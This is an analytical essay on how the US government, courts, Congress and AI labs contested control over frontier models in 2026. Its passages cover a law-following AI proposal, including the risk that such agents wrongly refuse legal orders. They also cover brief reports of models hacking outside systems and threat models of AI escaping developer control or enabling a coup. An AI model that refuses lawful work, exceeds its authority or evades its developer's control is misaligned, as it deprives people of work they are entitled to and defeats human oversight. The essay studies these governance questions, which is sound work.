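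Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the statute's meaning. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

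The wording partly supports each side. "Any person" helps the government because it is broader than "an adversary," but it only widens who can pose the risk and doesn't settle what they have to do. The neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest a hidden attack, but the same list includes "extract data," which a company can do without malice.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations under different laws, and neither court can overrule the other. The § 4713 designation is enough by itself to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. Judge Lin's ruling lifts the wider punishments. The preliminary rulings had already produced the same result by April, when MeriTalk reported that other agencies could keep using Claude and defense contractors could use it outside their Pentagon work.

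The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. One court thinks Hegseth made his March 3 determination to punish speech, while the other thinks he made it over a contract term. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not acted by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Clearinghouse still listed the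 Washington case as ongoing in mid-November, so the two sides hadn't settled it by then.

### Which powers the case tested

The case was about procurement. The government did not seize Claude's weights, and the Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. So the courts did not address whether a President can seize a model or order a lab to retrain one.

The courts did rule on part of the power to give the AI its instructions. A customer as large as the Pentagon can respond to a lab's limits by dropping the lab as a supplier. Anthropic's limits were also weaker than the public argument suggested. Its two exceptions existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them or of knowing whether the Pentagon had broken them. Anthropic had legal authority to object but very little effective control over how the Pentagon used the model. Training, by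 contrast, lets Anthropic shape what the model will do, but only before delivery.

The power to stop the AI was split too. The government could stop using Claude, but it didn't try to stop Anthropic from training models or running them for its own use. Hegseth's ban on contractors came closest to threatening the company's operations, but his own lawyers disowned it.

Judges provided a real check by reviewing the Secretary's decision, but Congress hardly took part. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out, and the committees didn't ask for more.

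Events outside the courtroom may be better evidence of bargaining power. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the refusal did the military little harm at first. Then in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Within weeks, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy the model, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites. A lab can refuse the government and face tolerable consequences when it has something the government can't buy elsewhere. A lab with the only superintelligence would have the most bargaining power of this kind, but it would also give a President the strongest reason to compel its cooperation instead of negotiating.

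### Secret agencies and opaque models

Resolving a contract dispute would not fix the problem that Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national-security lawyer, describes in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The inner box is the AI, because neither its developers nor the government officials using it can fully explain how it reaches an answer. The outer box is the secrecy of the agencies that use it, which prevents Congress, the courts and the public from seeing what the agencies are doing. An official could honestly assure a congressional committee that a targeting system works and be wrong, and no outsider would be able to tell.

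Deeks's main proposal is for Congress to model rules for high-risk national-security AI on the law on covert action, which requires the President to approve each operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. The AI rules would similarly require approval by senior officials and notice to Congress. She also wants stronger checks by lawyers and inspectors general inside the executive branch, who are allowed to see the secrets. In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), she named technology companies, foreign allies, and state and local governments as outsiders who can also help because they learn about secret programs through their work.

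The judges in Anthropic's cases could see much more of the outer box than Deeks's account suggests. The government filed its entire administrative record on the California court's public docket, including months of emails between Michael and Amodei. But the record was public because a rich company had a reason to sue, and it was about a contract, so it contained little about what the military did with Claude. It doesn't show, for example, whether an Anthropic executive who questioned Claude's use in one operation had a moral, legal or technical concern. For the inner box, the judges had to rely on sworn statements and the company's own descriptions of how the model would behave.

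Someone harmed by a secret AI program would have more trouble getting a court to hear their case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government would intercept their communications.

The dispute also shows how two of Deeks's remedies could fail. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's questioning of the operation as one reason the company was a risk, and other suppliers will have learned to ask fewer questions. Hegseth's letters show that an official can meet a notice requirement while telling Congress almost nothing. A covert-action law for AI would need some penalty for inadequate notice, such as cutting off the program's money until the committee gets the full information.

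### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, be built to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They worry about the "AI henchman," an agent that will commit any crime its boss orders.

O'Keefe and colleagues want an AI agent to obey a broad set of important laws, centered on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but not to enforce every parking rule. Since the law mostly places duties on people and organizations, they would have it place duties directly on AI agents too, which wouldn't require giving the agents any rights. They think programmers don't need to translate statutes into code, as earlier scholars imagined, because current models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about how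 they apply. An agent would check whether an action would be illegal if a human did it, and refuse if so. They leave many questions for later work, including how certain the agent should be before refusing.

If a President told the government's AI agents to freeze the bank accounts of opposition candidates, law-following agents could refuse, as the human officials they replaced could have. They would also be harder to bribe or frighten than those officials, and a President couldn't win them over by promising a pardon. A lab's law-following agents could likewise refuse a chief executive's order to break into a regulator's computers. This check works only if the President or chief executive can't simply replace the agents that refuse with ones that obey, so every agent able to do the job would need the same training. It also wouldn't stop orders that are dangerous but legal, such as the mass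 surveillance Anthropic objected to.

A harder problem is who decides what the law is. If Hegseth had asked law-following agents to carry out his decisions in March, they should have refused to enforce the ban on contractors, which no statute authorized. They might have sent back the § 3252 designation, because the Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary and Michael had written this one. It is less clear what they should have done with the § 4713 designation, which three appeals judges studied for months before splitting 2–1.

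If the agents follow the executive branch's own lawyers in such cases, a President can get a favorable legal opinion before giving the orders. If they follow the lab's reading of the law, the lab gets something close to the veto Hegseth complained about. Following the courts is better, but courts are slow and most secret programs never reach them. The most workable rule is probably for agents to obey court orders, refuse clear violations, and send doubtful cases to a human who has to sign for them. That rule would stop a crude coup but would be less effective against a President with a plausible legal theory.

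The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a more immediate difficulty, because the Pentagon could use it to call law-following AI a supply-chain risk. The majority said the statute is concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." On that reading, training an agent to refuse illegal orders could count as a restriction like any other. That argument would be awkward for a department that asked only for lawful uses. But the Pentagon could say that the agent might misjudge the law and refuse a legal order in combat, and the majority accepted a similar uncertainty about Claude as a reason for excluding it. The government would then buy its agents from a company that had not trained them to refuse illegal orders.

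Congress could prevent this by requiring law-following AI in government contracts, which would make refusing illegal instructions part of what the Pentagon had ordered. Someone outside the Pentagon would still have to test the agents, including those the Pentagon runs in secret.

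## How the White House, Congress, companies and voters divided over control, 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the terms on which the government could use a model. By the summer of 2026, the White House was also influencing when a lab could release a model and who could have it first. That influence affects every customer, not only the military. Congress has never passed a law giving the President that power, though several members now want to give it to the Commerce Department.

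### How a voluntary review turned into approval

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for labs to show advanced models to the government before releasing them. The order said it did not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter that took its two newest models offline.

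OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said it was "at the request of the US government." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes these events and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

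In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice the labs had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But the handling of GPT-5.6 looks like approval in practice. OpenAI wanted an open launch, the government asked for a limited one, and the broad launch waited until the government was satisfied. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as the administration's "current approach."

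The government gets the labs to comply by making requests they have reason to fear refusing. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A statute authorizes those controls, but no statute gives the government a general power to approve models. Bullock and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

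The threat is also weaker than it looks, because the June letter covered only foreign nationals. A lab that could check its users' nationality could obey such a letter and keep serving its American customers.

For now, the informality helps the President. A lab can challenge a formal order in court, as Anthropic did with the supply-chain designations, but it has little to challenge if it has agreed to a request. The administration has also kept the rules secret. It finished the framework in August without publishing it, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had seen it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so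 the two sources are not independent.

Critics on the left and the right fear favoritism. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model and refuse it to the Democrats. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects a government with approval power to punish companies it dislikes. Neither describes a case in which the White House has used the framework to help a party. The Center also accepts that a President may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to write the rules for such restrictions.

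The labs still decide which models to train, how to train them and how to use them internally. The executive order covers access to models before public release, so it doesn't apply to a model that a lab never releases.

### Shares, a pledge and a task force

On June 5 Trump also confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner." *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50% of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said he and Sanders weren't "that far apart" on the economics.

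They differ much more on control. Shares that only pay dividends give the government money but no say over the AI. A half stake with voting rights would let it choose directors, who can fire the chief executive. Either version would also give the government a financial interest in the companies whose releases it reviews.

On September 29, the White House chose a lighter arrangement, a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX). Trump called it "morally binding." Under it, the companies are to set up four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board members. It also mentions possible future laws. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns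 day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI," so the accord covers today's models, and its name doesn't mean anyone has built AI far more capable than people.

In October, Trump put four officials in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. One of its three vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo calling the company a risk. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned labs that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated," but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first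 meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Michael is building the system that labs will use to report hacks, breaches and other problems. It should help the government learn of problems sooner, but Anthropic would be reporting to an official who treated the company's questions about a military operation as evidence against it.

On December 3, the White House published the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each of the six companies is to:

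- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord gives the executive branch a public promise it can hold the companies to, but the companies hire the auditors and write the internal standards. The accord gives auditors no power to stop a model they find dangerous. Self-policing also started badly. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

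### Three bills in Congress

In the week of the White House deadlines, two new bills joined one already in Congress. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte first introduced in July. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on who does the testing and how much the government must approve, according to Hashim and colleagues:

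| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the labs | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The government |
| What a release requires | Meeting government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards |

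SAFE AI goes furthest on internal deployment, because government evaluators would test a model before the lab used it. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release. A law that covers only release could miss the most important system, because a company might get most of the benefit of a superintelligence by using it internally for research, trading or building the next model.

SAFE AI would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a lab's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in the spring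 of 2027, the government's regular testing would begin in late 2028.

Other proposals range from monitoring to prohibition:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, and in September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).
- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules (Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).
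- Anthropic's leaked draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

### What Congress would keep for itself

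SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER would all give new power to a department whose secretary the President can fire, the same one that sent Anthropic the June letter. A statute would help the labs by giving them known rules and a formal decision to challenge. But it would also make a blocking order harder to challenge than it is now, because under Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case, a President's position is strongest when Congress has authorized the act.

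Much therefore depends on the review that Congress writes into the law. The SAFE AI sponsors promise to provide due process and to limit emergency authority to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Labs could also challenge a licensing law itself, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) analyzes that risk under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

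The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto, so reversing an order the President supports would usually take two-thirds of both chambers. An expiration date would give Congress more leverage, because the President would have to ask Congress to renew the power, as happens with the Defense Production Act.

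Congress kept more power for itself in 1946, when it gave its joint committee on atomic energy a legal right to information. The closest current idea is a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Representative Ted Lieu has privately suggested to Democratic leaders if their party controls the House. The committee would be much more useful if it had a similar right to information, especially about models that companies never release to the public.

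In September the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the election. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027. They will decide which bills get a vote and choose the committee chairs, who can hold hearings and subpoena documents, including the secret framework.

The new majority won't be able to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax," can veto whatever passes. Bills that haven't become law expire when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats could try attaching AI rules to a spending or defense bill that Trump wants, but the subpoena is their strongest tool until an attempt like that succeeds.

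### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI has moved from asking for an international authority to asking for a stronger American one. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect AI systems above some threshold of capability, require audits and restrict deployment. It also suggested that major governments might set up a joint project for the leading labs to join.

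OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint dealt mostly with domestic policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it proposed writing several states' AI laws into federal law, which would then override state law, and making CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. One set of national rules is easier for a company to follow than fifty sets of state rules. Six months later, OpenAI is losing the argument for overriding the states, since the three main bills in Congress all leave stronger state laws in place.

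Hashim and colleagues report that by early December, Altman and Brockman were calling for standards to make sure people "remain in control of the future." Hardly anyone would object to that goal, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether company executives, the President or Congress should have that control.

Amodei has been more open about the danger from companies like Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he included AI companies among the groups that might use powerful AI to seize power, and said their governance deserves scrutiny. But Anthropic's draft bill gave outsiders less power than the essay might suggest, because labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably have made a dangerous model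 legally harder to stop than it is today. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The high bar for blocking a model suits a company that sells models. Anthropic also had a better reason to want one, having spent seven months in court against an administration that, one judge found, had punished it for its speech. A vague power to block models would give such an administration another way to do that. But the high bar would also apply to an honest regulator with strong but incomplete evidence that a model was dangerous.

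In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Their request concerns work inside the labs, where release rules have the least effect.

A lab may have good reasons to keep a model from the public. Anthropic gave Mythos to only a handful of partners at first because of the model's hacking ability. But if a lab kept a superintelligence to itself, its leaders would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier, even if they had withheld the system out of caution. An outside evaluator who tests internal models would at least know the system existed.

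### What voters want

Polls show that Americans want limits on AI, but show less clearly who they want to set them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the fall of 2025. Nearly two-thirds said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only about one in twenty favored fast development without regulation. A recent poll by the newsletter *Transformer* found that voters want the next President to back an AI slowdown.

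Voters who want a slowdown don't necessarily trust the government to run one. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In each case, about six in ten had little or none. Pew asked before the Anthropic dispute and the White House's secret framework, so opinion may have changed. Its question was also about "the government" as a whole, and someone who distrusts the President might still trust a judge or an independent tester.

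Politicians in both parties think voters want safeguards. In *Transformer*'s series on the 2028 election, Representative Nathaniel Moran advises fellow Republicans to respond to voters' worries about AI with protections that still let the country move fast, and Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to act.
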